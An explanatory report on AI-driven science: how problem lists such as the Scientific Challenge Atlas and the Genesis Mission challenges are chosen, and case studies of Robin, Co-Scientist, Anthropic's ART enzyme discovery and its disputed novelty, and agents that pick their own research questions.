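Bloom says the Erdős problems came from dozens of mathematicians talking and building on each other's ideas. The Atlas team wanted to see whether AI could imitate that process much faster. According to Dnews, the team gave hundreds of agents as much time and as many tokens as they needed, and told them to look for problems that seemed important and solvable. The agents could use recent papers as well as their existing knowledge.

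To estimate how hard a proposed problem would be, the team had AI systems reproduce published results, then estimated how much more effort a new result would take. This probably underestimates the difficulty of new problems, because a published result is already known to be achievable and the model may have read how to achieve it.

The estimates may also leave out the cost of failed attempts. The Atlas cites AlphaProof Nexus's figure of a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem, which excludes that cost. A funder who used this figure to budget for a whole list would run out of money early.

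Neither Dnews nor the Atlas explains who picked the four problems from the agents' proposals, how many proposals they rejected or why. This is a serious gap because the choice was supposed to rest on human judgement. OpenAI helps develop the list and sells models that people may use to solve the problems, so publishing the rejected proposals would help show that nobody chose problems to suit its models. The organisers say they will refine problem statements and mark new versions, which should help with ambiguities like the one in Erdős Problem 728.

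A list can also come from the people who have the problems. Pillar VC's *Launching* (2026) describes the investment firm's Challengescape, a directory of questions AI could help with, each from a laboratory that has the data and expertise. More than 120 researchers had joined by July. Each entry has a contact who can explain why the question matters, but laboratories looking for free help have an incentive to call their problems important.

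### The Genesis Mission's 26 challenges

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of US science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy leads the mission and published a list of 26 challenges for it in February 2026. The department chose each one for its potential to deliver "measurable benefits", according to Control Design's *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges* (2026).

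FedScoop's *Energy Department identifies 26 Genesis Mission challenges* reports that each challenge comes with a proposed AI "solution", a justification and a statement of its national impact. The Atlas instead sets the question and leaves the method to the solver. Some of the department's challenges, such as "bridging the gap between scientific discovery and commercially viable products", are too broad for anyone to say when a team has met them.

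Others have numerical targets. According to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*, these include halving the time it takes to deploy nuclear plants, cutting their operating costs by more than half and making decisions on grid connections up to 100 times faster. Ten of the 26 challenges concern nuclear systems, which is unsurprising because the Department of Energy is responsible for both nuclear energy and the country's nuclear weapons. A health ministry with the same budget would have chosen very different problems.

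The money goes out as grants. In March the department invited applications for $293 million, according to Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*, a guide for applicants, counts 21 topics with roughly 99 focus areas, within which teams propose their own projects. There are two phases:

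- Phase I lasts nine months. Teams build a research workflow that uses AI and test whether it really speeds up discovery or improves predictions.
- Phase II lasts three years and pays $6 million to $15 million. Each team must include a national laboratory and a company.

The Department of Energy's call *The Genesis Mission* (2026) sets a deadline of 17 December 2026 for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II.

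In July the department selected 278 projects. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that the largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve reactor development times and operating costs. The award is four times the top of the range in the guide for applicants.

A second round added 12 three-year projects worth $159 million. One of them will use AI to speed up supercomputer calculations of quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million* gives a first-year total of $434 million and 297 grants, but July's 278 grants and the 12 new ones add up to only 290. It is unclear whether the $434 million includes any of the $320 million that the department announced for AI capabilities in December 2025, which insideHPC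 covered in *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

Researchers with government grants still have to define success for each project. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates and tests variations of computer code, to the Frontier supercomputer to make scientific programs run faster. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, said that work that could have taken months or years took days. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, he also described how much depended on defining the goal. His team designed the scoring to emphasise correct results because code can easily run faster by calculating the wrong thing. Experts still had to review the output.

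### Why AI companies pick the problems they do

AI companies give several reasons for doing science themselves. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *The Economist* he wanted to understand the universe, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company cares about the work. Science can also make them money. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded, has 17 potential drugs in development. But *The Economist*'s *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* argues that they probably do science mainly because it is the best way to improve their models.

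AI companies train models partly by giving them tasks with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a program marks each one, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. This works only if the marking is reliable and the tasks are hard enough to teach the model something. Models now do well on most exam questions, so companies are running out of hard ones. Unproved theorems suit this training because they are very hard, the model can't have memorised a proof, and Lean can check any attempt.

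A theorem that interests six people may be as useful for training AI as one that interests every mathematician. Some people have speculated that OpenAI's mass release of mathematics papers in October was a by-product of a training run. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain why the company gave its agents thousands of problems of very uneven importance.

Scientific American reports that AI companies search the literature for open problems their models can solve, and that they keep finding easy ones that only looked hard. This can be useful, because experts and students may avoid a problem once it has a reputation for difficulty, while a company that tries everything will return to it. It also means that the models' abilities determine which answers mathematics gets.

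Companies can let others choose the problems. Meta says in *Advancing Science Together* (2026) that mathematicians choose the questions in its mathematics work and make sure that the Lean statements express what they mean. OpenAI's part in the Atlas could similarly leave the choice to outside scientists if they come to write most of the entries.

What companies learn from mathematics may carry over to other sciences. *The Economist* describes preliminary research in which training a Qwen model on questions about protein folding also improved its spatial and general reasoning. If the result holds up, companies have a reason to work on biology too. They would still favour biological problems whose answers a computer can check, because waiting months for a laboratory result slows training.

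### The McNamara fallacy

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, became notorious for judging progress by numbers such as enemy deaths, and critics named the McNamara fallacy after him. People who commit it measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest, assume the rest is unimportant and end up treating it as if it didn't exist.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Harshit Bisht and colleagues distinguish "technology-push", where people start with a tool and look for a use for it, from "demand-pull", where they start with a need. They see technology-push in AI-run research. Machine learning needs a numerical score to improve against, and usually a lot of data in a convenient format, so researchers who want to use AI drift towards problems that have both.

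Their example is the search for solid materials to carry ions inside a battery. A system such as MatterGen can propose materials to fit whatever property someone specifies. Ion conductivity is an obvious choice, but a good conductor may react with the rest of the battery, crack during manufacture or be impossible to recycle. People who know the field have to judge which of these problems currently holds batteries back, and the AI works from their judgement.

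The criticism only partly fits the Genesis Mission. The department began with needs, such as cheaper power, so its choice of areas was largely demand-pull. The risk is that needs then qualify only if meeting them brings "measurable benefits". Construction time is easier to measure than public trust in a reactor, and a team with a target of halving construction time has little reason to spend money on earning that trust.

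The criticism applies more to the Atlas, because it includes only checkable problems. A more uniform list could also lead to more uniform answers, since different models tend to propose similar hypotheses, as Bisht and colleagues found in a separate experiment.

### What 41.3 million papers can and can't show

Bisht and colleagues base their claim that AI already narrows research on Hao and colleagues (2026), who analysed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

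Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify the papers that had used AI. To measure the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then compared the spread of the papers that had used AI with the spread of those that hadn't.

Nobody assigned AI to scientists at random, so the figures don't show what AI caused. Suppose the heads of large laboratories publish nine papers a year and everyone else publishes three, with or without AI. If only the heads take up AI, users will publish three times as many papers as non-users even though AI made no difference. Following the same scientists before and after they adopt AI would help, but people often take up a new tool just as they get a new grant or move to a busier topic.

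The evidence for narrowing has a similar problem. AI works best where data are plentiful, so papers that use it will cluster there even if every scientist would have picked the same topic without AI. The 4.63% effect is also small, and might differ under another measure of distance between topics. It doesn't measure whether the neglected topics were important. Bisht and colleagues conclude that hard problems with little data "go untouched", which is plausible but goes beyond what these figures support.

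Most of the 41.3 million papers also predate research agents. An agent that costs $300 per attempt could widen the range of problems studied by trying ones too obscure to build a career on, as it did with some Erdős problems. But thousands of users could equally point their agents at the same public list. The Department of Energy could help find out which happens. It knows which applicants narrowly won a Genesis grant and which narrowly lost, and comparing what the two groups study over the next few years would be much closer to a fair experiment.

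### Paying for the problems outside the Atlas

The Atlas's organisers deliberately exclude problems whose answers can't be checked. They admire the Erdős problems partly because people can judge an answer without first settling what knowledge or creativity is, and they want problems in other sciences to be as simple to judge. They don't call the excluded problems unimportant, so they stop short of the last two steps of McNamara's fallacy.

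This is a good defence of the Atlas as a test of AI. It is weaker if governments use the Atlas to allocate money, which is what its organisers have in mind. Rick Stevens of Argonne, another of its creators, told *Science* that it should help policymakers decide where to direct resources, Dnews reports. According to the Scientific Challenge Atlas, the organisers hypothesise that a "meaningful fraction" of important problems need only reasoning and computing. Because the list leaves out problems that need anything more, it can't show how large that fraction is, and a funder who saw only the list could easily overestimate it.

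Many excluded problems lack data, and may qualify once a funder pays for the missing measurements. Protein folding is an example. AlphaFold succeeded because laboratories had spent decades producing a large collection of carefully labelled structures. But the Federation of American Scientists' *AI for science* explains why funders probably spend too little on shared datasets and tests, which benefit a whole field but often bring no special benefit to the team that makes them. Researchers also plan around the grants available, so they ask what dataset they could build for $500,000 to $1 million, and seldom ask which dataset would transform the field, whatever its cost.

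Funders could start cheaply by collecting records of failed experiments. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which chemists trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses. The model then predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. Journals rarely publish such failures, so funders could make depositing them a condition of every grant.

Other problems lack an agreed test. A funder then has to pay people to work out what would count as an answer, and involve enough of the field that others accept the result. For batteries, this might mean bringing chemists, manufacturers and recyclers together to agree on a durability test and on how much conductivity they would give up to pass it. Some questions will never have such a test, but funders can still support them with long grants to people whose judgement they trust, and with recognition prizes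 afterwards.

None of this will look attractive next to an Atlas entry with a token estimate and a promised answer within a year. A funder who ranks all proposals by cost and speed will keep choosing those with checkable answers, and so has to set aside money for the others before ranking.

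## Biology: drug candidates and a CRISPR-like system

Most open problems in biology would fail the Scientific Challenge Atlas's entry test, because answering them requires an experiment. An agent can read the literature and suggest what to try, but people still grow the cells and add the drug. People also gave Robin and Co-Scientist, two systems featured in *Nature* papers in 2026, a definite goal, such as finding a drug for a named disease. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on a looser task, in which its agents searched DNA databases for unusual enzymes and one agent noticed a pattern that nobody had told it to look for.

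### Robin and a disease of the retina

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin by combining agents that search the literature with an agent called Finch that analyses experimental data. The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease as input: dry age-related macular degeneration, in which cells at the back of the eye slowly die. The disease is a common cause of blindness, and the few approved drugs only slow an advanced form of it.

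Robin first listed processes behind the disease that a laboratory could study in a dish. It searched the literature on each one, and a language model ranked the resulting proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to look for drugs that increase phagocytosis in the retinal pigment epithelium, the process by which this layer of cells swallows the worn-out tips of the eye's light-sensing cells.

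Robin ranked candidate drugs in the same way. People then tested some of them on a line of human retinal cells and gave the measurements to Finch. The best of this first batch was Y-27632, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin suggested checking which genes the compound switched on. People ran the experiment, and Finch picked out the gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, a plausible lead because fatty deposits build up under the retina in this disease.

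In the second round, Robin proposed ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. Ghareeb and colleagues, who first described the work in the preprint *Robin* (2025), report that ripasudil increased phagocytosis about 7.5-fold.

The Robin paper credits the system with all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main text. People chose the disease, worked out the practical details and ran the experiments. They also wrote the prompts for how Finch should handle each kind of data, a task that takes expertise.

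The weakest part of the work is its success criterion. Phagocytosis in a dish is only a proxy for saving someone's sight. If the disease kills retinal cells mainly for reasons other than impaired phagocytosis, a drug could easily pass Robin's test and do nothing for patients.

### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, criticises them, and gives them chess-style ratings based on simulated debates. It then combines and rewrites the best ones. Scientists can add ideas and comments during the process. Gottweis and colleagues described three tests of the system in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025).

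In one test, the system looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed about 30 of its top suggestions and chose five to test in the laboratory. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, halved cell survival in the most sensitive cell line at a concentration of only 7 nanomolar.

Some of those drugs already had supporting evidence, so the team also asked for candidates that nobody had tried against this leukaemia. The specialists picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked in three cell lines. It halved survival at 13 nanomolar in the most sensitive line but needed far higher doses in the other two. Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6 because it blocks a protein that helps cells survive stress. Other laboratories have found that it also blocks KIT, a protein that many leukaemia cells depend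 on, so it may have worked for a different reason.

Many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so four hits out of eight may be less impressive than it sounds. To tell how much Co-Scientist contributed, somebody would have to test drugs that the same specialists chose without it. The specialists also filtered Co-Scientist's suggestions and may have thrown out the worst ones, which makes its contribution harder to judge.

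### Liver scarring and borrowed tails

The test on liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure, did include a comparison. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, tested three kinds of drug that Co-Scientist had suggested and two that he had picked himself. He used organoids, tiny clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of Co-Scientist's three reduced the scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. One of the and successful drugs was vorinostat, which doctors use to treat a lymphoma of the skin. A scarring signal changes how cells pack their DNA, and *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Peltz and colleagues, 2025) reports that vorinostat reduced those changes by 91%.

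Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chose better. If two of the five were going to work no matter who picked them, there would be a 30% chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three. The suggestions may not have been very original either. Steven O'Reilly, a researcher at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that these drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis.

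For the remaining test, José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London chose a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. Certain small pieces of DNA spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. The shells have no tails of their own, and a virus that infects bacteria needs a tail to get into a cell, so the question was how these pieces reach so many different species. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a short description of the problem. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the pieces use tails from many different viruses, which the Imperial team had found after years of work.

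Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. *New Scientist* later pointed out that the team had published a paper in 2023 about these pieces of DNA taking viral tails, and that Co-Scientist had received it. The system still had to infer that they take tails from viruses of different species. But the people who wrote the prompt had chosen the right question and supplied most of the information needed to answer it. They could also check the answer immediately because they had already done the experiments.

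### How far the candidates are from patients

| Candidate | Proposed for | Best laboratory result | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripasudil | Dry macular degeneration | About 7.5 times as much phagocytosis in a retinal cell line | Approved in Japan for glaucoma |
| Binimetinib | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Halved cell survival at 7 nanomolar | Approved for melanoma |
| KIRA6 | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Halved cell survival at 13 nanomolar | Research compound |
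| Vorinostat | Liver fibrosis | 91% reduction in changes to DNA packing in organoids | Approved for a skin lymphoma |

All these results come from cells or organoids. Three of the four candidates are approved drugs, so doctors already know a good deal about their side effects, and a trial could start sooner than for an unapproved molecule such as KIRA6, the fourth candidate.

A drug approved for one disease may not be suitable for another. Ripasudil eye drops act at the front of the eye, but for the new use, enough of the drug would have to reach the retina. Vorinostat can cause fatigue and low platelet counts, which a cancer patient may accept more readily than someone taking it for years to protect their liver. These candidates would still have to pass trials for their new uses, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

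### What Anthropic asked its agents to find

Anthropic formed a biology group in spring 2026 and set up its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. The group's first published search was for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria use some of them to sense invading viruses, and biologists use others as laboratory tools.

Researchers usually search a huge DNA database by writing a program that looks for a set list of features. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such a program misses anything unusual that isn't on its list. A human expert can spot unusual features but cannot read billions of sequences. The Anthropic team wanted to know whether AI agents could spot them instead.

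The agents, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, searched 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that the team gave them five examples of reverse transcriptases but has not described the exact prompts. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the team also told them to look for undescribed partner genes right beside the reverse transcriptase gene, since neighbouring genes may work together.

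One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The work took 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens over 21.5 hours, with no human input, according to the preprint totals given by Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people. Anthropic gives the number of finalists as 20 in its announcement.

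The search was probably cheap. Its 215.6 million tokens would cost about $11,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price for output. Anthropic's own costs will differ, and agents read far more than they write, with reading usually costing less per token.

### The pattern an agent saw "by eye"

The discovery came from a side task. A supervising agent sent another to examine the DNA just in front of the genes for an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The brief did not mention repeats. The second agent loaded the DNA as plain text, written in the letters A, C, G and T. SMARTmania reports that the agent called the stretch "spectacular" in its log because it could see an array of repeats directly in the text, possibly like those of CRISPR. The same short motif recurred, with a longer gap after each copy.

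The agent then counted the copies, measured the gaps, compared the layout with known systems and searched the literature before writing a report for people to read. Anthropic's scientists studied the system in the laboratory and named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

People had good reason to select this report. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of the best-known gene-editing tools, as a strange run of repeats. ART combines a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, and Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share this combination of features. All of those systems can cut, copy or paste DNA. The case for investigating ART still depends on an analogy, however. ART has none of the *cas* genes that make CRISPR's cutting proteins,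 and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR.

### Ten more searches that missed it

Anthropic repeated the search ten times with the same set-up and instructions. None of the runs found the repeats, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026).

Another of the company's experiments helps explain why. The team asked seven of its models to describe the system from the same DNA. When people pasted the sequence into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the models got the DNA in files and had analysis tools, the rate for one of them dropped to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, the model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat.

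Any strong model that happened to look at the right stretch of DNA could easily see the repeats. Few agents looked, because agents with good software tend to run it instead of reading the data. This suggests that having agents read some raw sequence around every odd enzyme they find would be an easy improvement.

The reruns also affect how much credit the method deserves. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from zero to about one in four. The original run can't be counted as an ordinary eleventh attempt, because the team did the reruns only after it had succeeded. Anyone who wants another find like this should budget for many searches. At the price above, all eleven would have cost about $120,000, excluding the laboratory work. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the ten failures, since most of the AI results in mathematics were published without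 that information.

### What the tests showed

People took a larger part after the agents filed their reports. In this second phase, according to the preprint as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

They found that cells read the array out as a set of distinct short RNAs. In CRISPR, similar RNAs guide the cutting protein to its target, so this result slightly strengthens the comparison. Data that other researchers published in 2022 on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria also provided supporting evidence. Fifteen minutes after infection, these short RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA. A virus that makes so much of something this early in an infection probably benefits from it.

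But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or does anything with these RNAs, or what the whole system does for the virus. The partner protein's function is also unknown. "These are very interesting preliminary results," Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, but added that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

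### The claim from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist with a recent doctorate from the University of Copenhagen, came forward days after the announcement. His group, he said, had already spent four years on these enzymes. He first found them in jumbo phages in 2022, and the group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The enzymes also appear in a patent application a company filed in 2023 with Mestre as a co-inventor. The group had not published its findings, but Mestre said it had known about the repeats for more than a year.

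The group had also used Claude regularly for about three years, for tasks such as writing code and drafting manuscripts. Mestre shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on jumbotrons with the model. He was particularly struck that his group had analysed the same 2022 infection data a year earlier and had told Claude about the results. Zimmer reviewed Slack messages, figures and other records, and writes that they seem to show Claude was extensively involved in the research.

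Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", but that he did not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately and could not prove that it had. He said information from his group might have reached Claude through training, but he considered it more plausible that people had steered the search with more prior knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic answered that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work describing the ART system. It did not reply to CNN's request for comment on the suggestion about human guidance.

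Anthropic's own experiments offer some evidence against both explanations, if its account of them is accurate. The ten reruns used the same instructions, so at least some of them should have found ART if the prompt had pointed towards jumbo phages or repeats, or if the model had learned from Mestre's drafts to hunt for these systems. Mestre doubted that agents could have found the systems so quickly, because the RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence. But four models picked out the repeats almost every time when given the DNA, so an agent would not have needed inside information to spot them. The drafts could still have had a subtler influence, for example by making a model quicker to treat such a pattern as important.

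Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the prompts and the complete session logs. With Mestre's consent, outsiders could search the training data for passages from his drafts. A simpler test would be to give the same DNA to a model that Anthropic trained before the Copenhagen group uploaded anything about the repeats.

### How autonomous the search was

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny quotes a stronger claim from the same announcement, that the scientists' involvement was "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". That claim describes the 21.5-hour search well but omits the second phase, when the authors directed the analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, more carefully credited the find "mostly, though not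 entirely" to Claude.

The initial prompt also relied on human knowledge of biology. People chose the database, the five examples and the focus on reverse transcriptases, a family that had already yielded useful tools. They also told the agents that partner genes were a promising sign. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the field, and that its lead author used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing. A team without that background might have given the agents a much less fruitful task.

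Still, Anthropic's agents had more freedom than Robin, which proposed drugs to reach a measurable goal. The agents had to decide what counted as interesting, and the crucial observation was unrelated to the features in their brief. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls this "a real shift" from asking a model to analyse a dataset. The clearest case of machine judgement came when an agent stopped to investigate an oddity, but humans chose where to search and which report to test.

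### Who could tell whether it was new

Part of the system was already known. In 2021 a paper in the *Journal of Virology* described the reverse transcriptase of MarsHill, a jumbo phage isolated from pig farms. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that this paper also described a non-coding region beside the enzyme. A 2023 paper reported such an enzyme in every giant *Staphylococcus* phage analysed. Neither paper described the repeats. Anthropic acknowledges the earlier work on the enzyme and claims credit only for finding the array, the partner gene and the link between them.

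Anthropic and Mestre can both be right about the rest, because "new" can mean either unpublished or unknown. As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic was the first to describe the complete system publicly, but other people already knew about it. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, had discussed the enzymes with Mestre for years and told Zimmer, "Many of us know about these systems."

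An agent can check whether a finding has appeared in papers or patents, but not whether it is in a draft dissertation or came up in a conversation at a conference. Anthropic's biologists could recognise why the pattern was interesting and still not know who else was working on it. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, read the preprint before its release and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", but that doesn't establish that nobody had seen it before. The people best placed to judge novelty were the few groups that study reverse transcriptases in phages, and at least one of them was a competitor.

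Anthropic could have asked several of those groups before announcing a discovery, though a rival who heard about the result might have rushed to publish first. It could have protected its priority, with little downside, by posting the preprint as a description of the system and calling it a discovery only after specialists had responded. The question of when to claim a discovery is becoming more urgent because others are making similar findings. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers posted a preprint on comparable arrays, which they had found beside a different family of enzymes using a model trained only on DNA.

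The dispute has already harmed Anthropic and science. Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models, and Shipman has heard from colleagues who worry that Anthropic trains on their prompts. As with the mathematicians' quarrel over Navier–Stokes, this fear may make researchers share less, whether or not anyone misused their data.

### When a pattern becomes a breakthrough

The history of CRISPR is the best argument both for taking ART seriously and for waiting. Japanese researchers reported the repeats in *E. coli* in 1987 and said they did not know what the repeats were for. In 2005 several groups noticed that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Experiments in 2007 showed that these sequences made bacteria immune to the matching viruses. In 2012 researchers showed that they could program the system to cut DNA of their choice, and this work won the Nobel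 Prize in 2020.

Anyone who called the repeats a breakthrough in 1987 would have been right, but would have had no good reason for saying so. Genomes contain many repeats, and most never lead to a tool. ART is a step or two beyond the 1987 stage, since the team has shown that the array produces separate RNAs. It has not reached the 2007 stage, because nobody has shown what the system does.

Biologists next need to show that the enzyme makes DNA and that it uses the array's RNAs to do so. They could also delete the array from a phage and see what the virus loses. To support a claim about gene editing, they would then have to show that changing one of the RNAs makes the system act on a different piece of DNA. If ART failed at any of these steps, it could still be a real biological system, and biologists could still learn something about viruses from it.

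Public claims went beyond this evidence. Amodei wrote that the company suspected ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement. He also wrote that ART's usefulness for biotechnology, "if any", was not yet clear, which fits the experimental results better.

A recognition prize makes more sense than a bounty for a find like this, because nobody could have thought to request it. A committee could wait until ART's function is known before deciding who contributed what. Meanwhile, a funder could pay for the missing experiments. The Copenhagen group, which has studied these enzymes for four years, would be an obvious first choice.

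## Agents that choose their own research question

Anthropic's biologists told their agents which family of enzymes to search. Some researchers now also let agents decide what to study, but so far mostly as an experiment. *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

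### What people decided for The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist to do machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes how human reviewers judged the system's papers.

People chose the subfield and the venue, a workshop on the limits of deep learning and ideas that had failed to improve it, held at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* explains that the team picked this workshop for its broad scope. Given the workshop's theme as a prompt, the system produced ideas, experiments and papers, and people kept the most promising ones at each stage. They selected three papers for fit with the theme, working code and correct formatting, and submitted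 them without editing the text.

Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's theme. The team then withdrew it, as planned for any AI-written paper. The other two papers fell below the threshold. Since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, one success in three is modest, especially after people had chosen which papers to submit. The team judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard.

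Lu and colleagues defend the filtering by arguing that without it, the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair answer to anyone who doubts that the system can produce such a paper. But readers would also need the discarded papers to know how often it does, just as the cost of an AI proof depends on the failed attempts.

### Six checks for a research question

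*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions: setting the area, formulating a specific question and selecting which outputs to report. In the paper's experiment, a person set the area in one or two sentences, an agent formulated the question, and nobody selected the outputs because every run counted.

The system is an ordinary coding agent with a long set of written instructions. GPT-6.1 Sol does the research. GPT-6 Astra criticises its five best questions once, and Claude Opus 5.5 reruns the finished study and reviews the draft. The agent has 12 hours to write a draft and two more to respond to the review. It does all its own computing on one laptop.

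To find a question, the agent first writes down the three that come to mind most readily and gives them at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. It then lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, and describes what each can do without naming it. For each capability, it looks outside computer science for people who could not make some judgement before and now could. From this it writes at least twelve more questions, of which no more than a third may concern any one technology or field. Each question then has to face six checks:

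1. Could the study do without the new technology? If so, the technology is only decoration.
2. Has anyone already applied the technology, or an existing method, to the same problem?
3. Does the main result simply follow from definitions or from how the data came about?
4. If the study relies on an AI's judgements, can public records confirm or refute them?
5. Can the agent actually use the technology or its published outputs?
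6. Which decision would each possible answer change, and in which direction?

The agent revises or drops any question that fails one of the first four checks, and drops any that fails the fifth or sixth. It then scores the remaining questions on impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and picks the one with the highest total.

The agent applies the checks itself, so nothing enforces them. In one run, it noted that people could have studied the mathematics of its chosen question before 2024, but it kept the question.

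### Thirteen development runs

Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs and changed the instructions between them. The topics changed too, often sharply.

| Run | Research model | What the instructions said about the area | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Sol | Nothing | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A classical probability problem |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | 9 of 16 on AI or tools for it | Silent errors in coding agents' editing tools |
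| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI researchers | 16 of 19 on AI or research practice | Whether agents check less when results support a hypothesis |
| 8 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Same as run 6 | 4 of 15 on AI or research practice | When to reuse archived learning curves |
| 9 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | None on AI or research practice, 11 of 15 on computer systems | Document retrieval |
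| 11 | GPT-6.1 Sol | No field, with a hint about societal problems | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Industrial chemicals (PFAS) in drinking water |
| 13 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same hint, starting from new technologies | 15 of 15 on societal problems | Translating Japan's new weather warnings |

When given no research area, the agent thought of two questions and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. In run 10, seven of its 15 questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. The instructions had limited its storage and computing, and it seems to have drawn these topics from those limits.

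The jump in run 11 is large but not very surprising, since the new sentence suggested societal problems and the agent followed the suggestion. An effect from merely naming the readers would be more interesting, but comparing runs 6 and 9 can't isolate one because the research model also changed. In run 8, GPT-6.1 Sol had the same intended readers as Claude in run 6 and wrote only four questions about AI or research practice, so most of the fall in such questions between runs 6 and 9 came with the change of model. Run 13 also points to differences between models, because 14 of Claude's 15 questions used Japanese institutions and data, while GPT-6.1 Sol's runs used none.

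Fujimura describes these results as observations rather than controlled comparisons. Other parts of the instructions also changed, most versions had only one run, and Fujimura classified the questions alone. No run removed the field without adding the hint, so nobody knows what the agent would choose if it were simply told to study anything under the later procedure. Ten runs of each version with one model would be a much better test and need little more than time.

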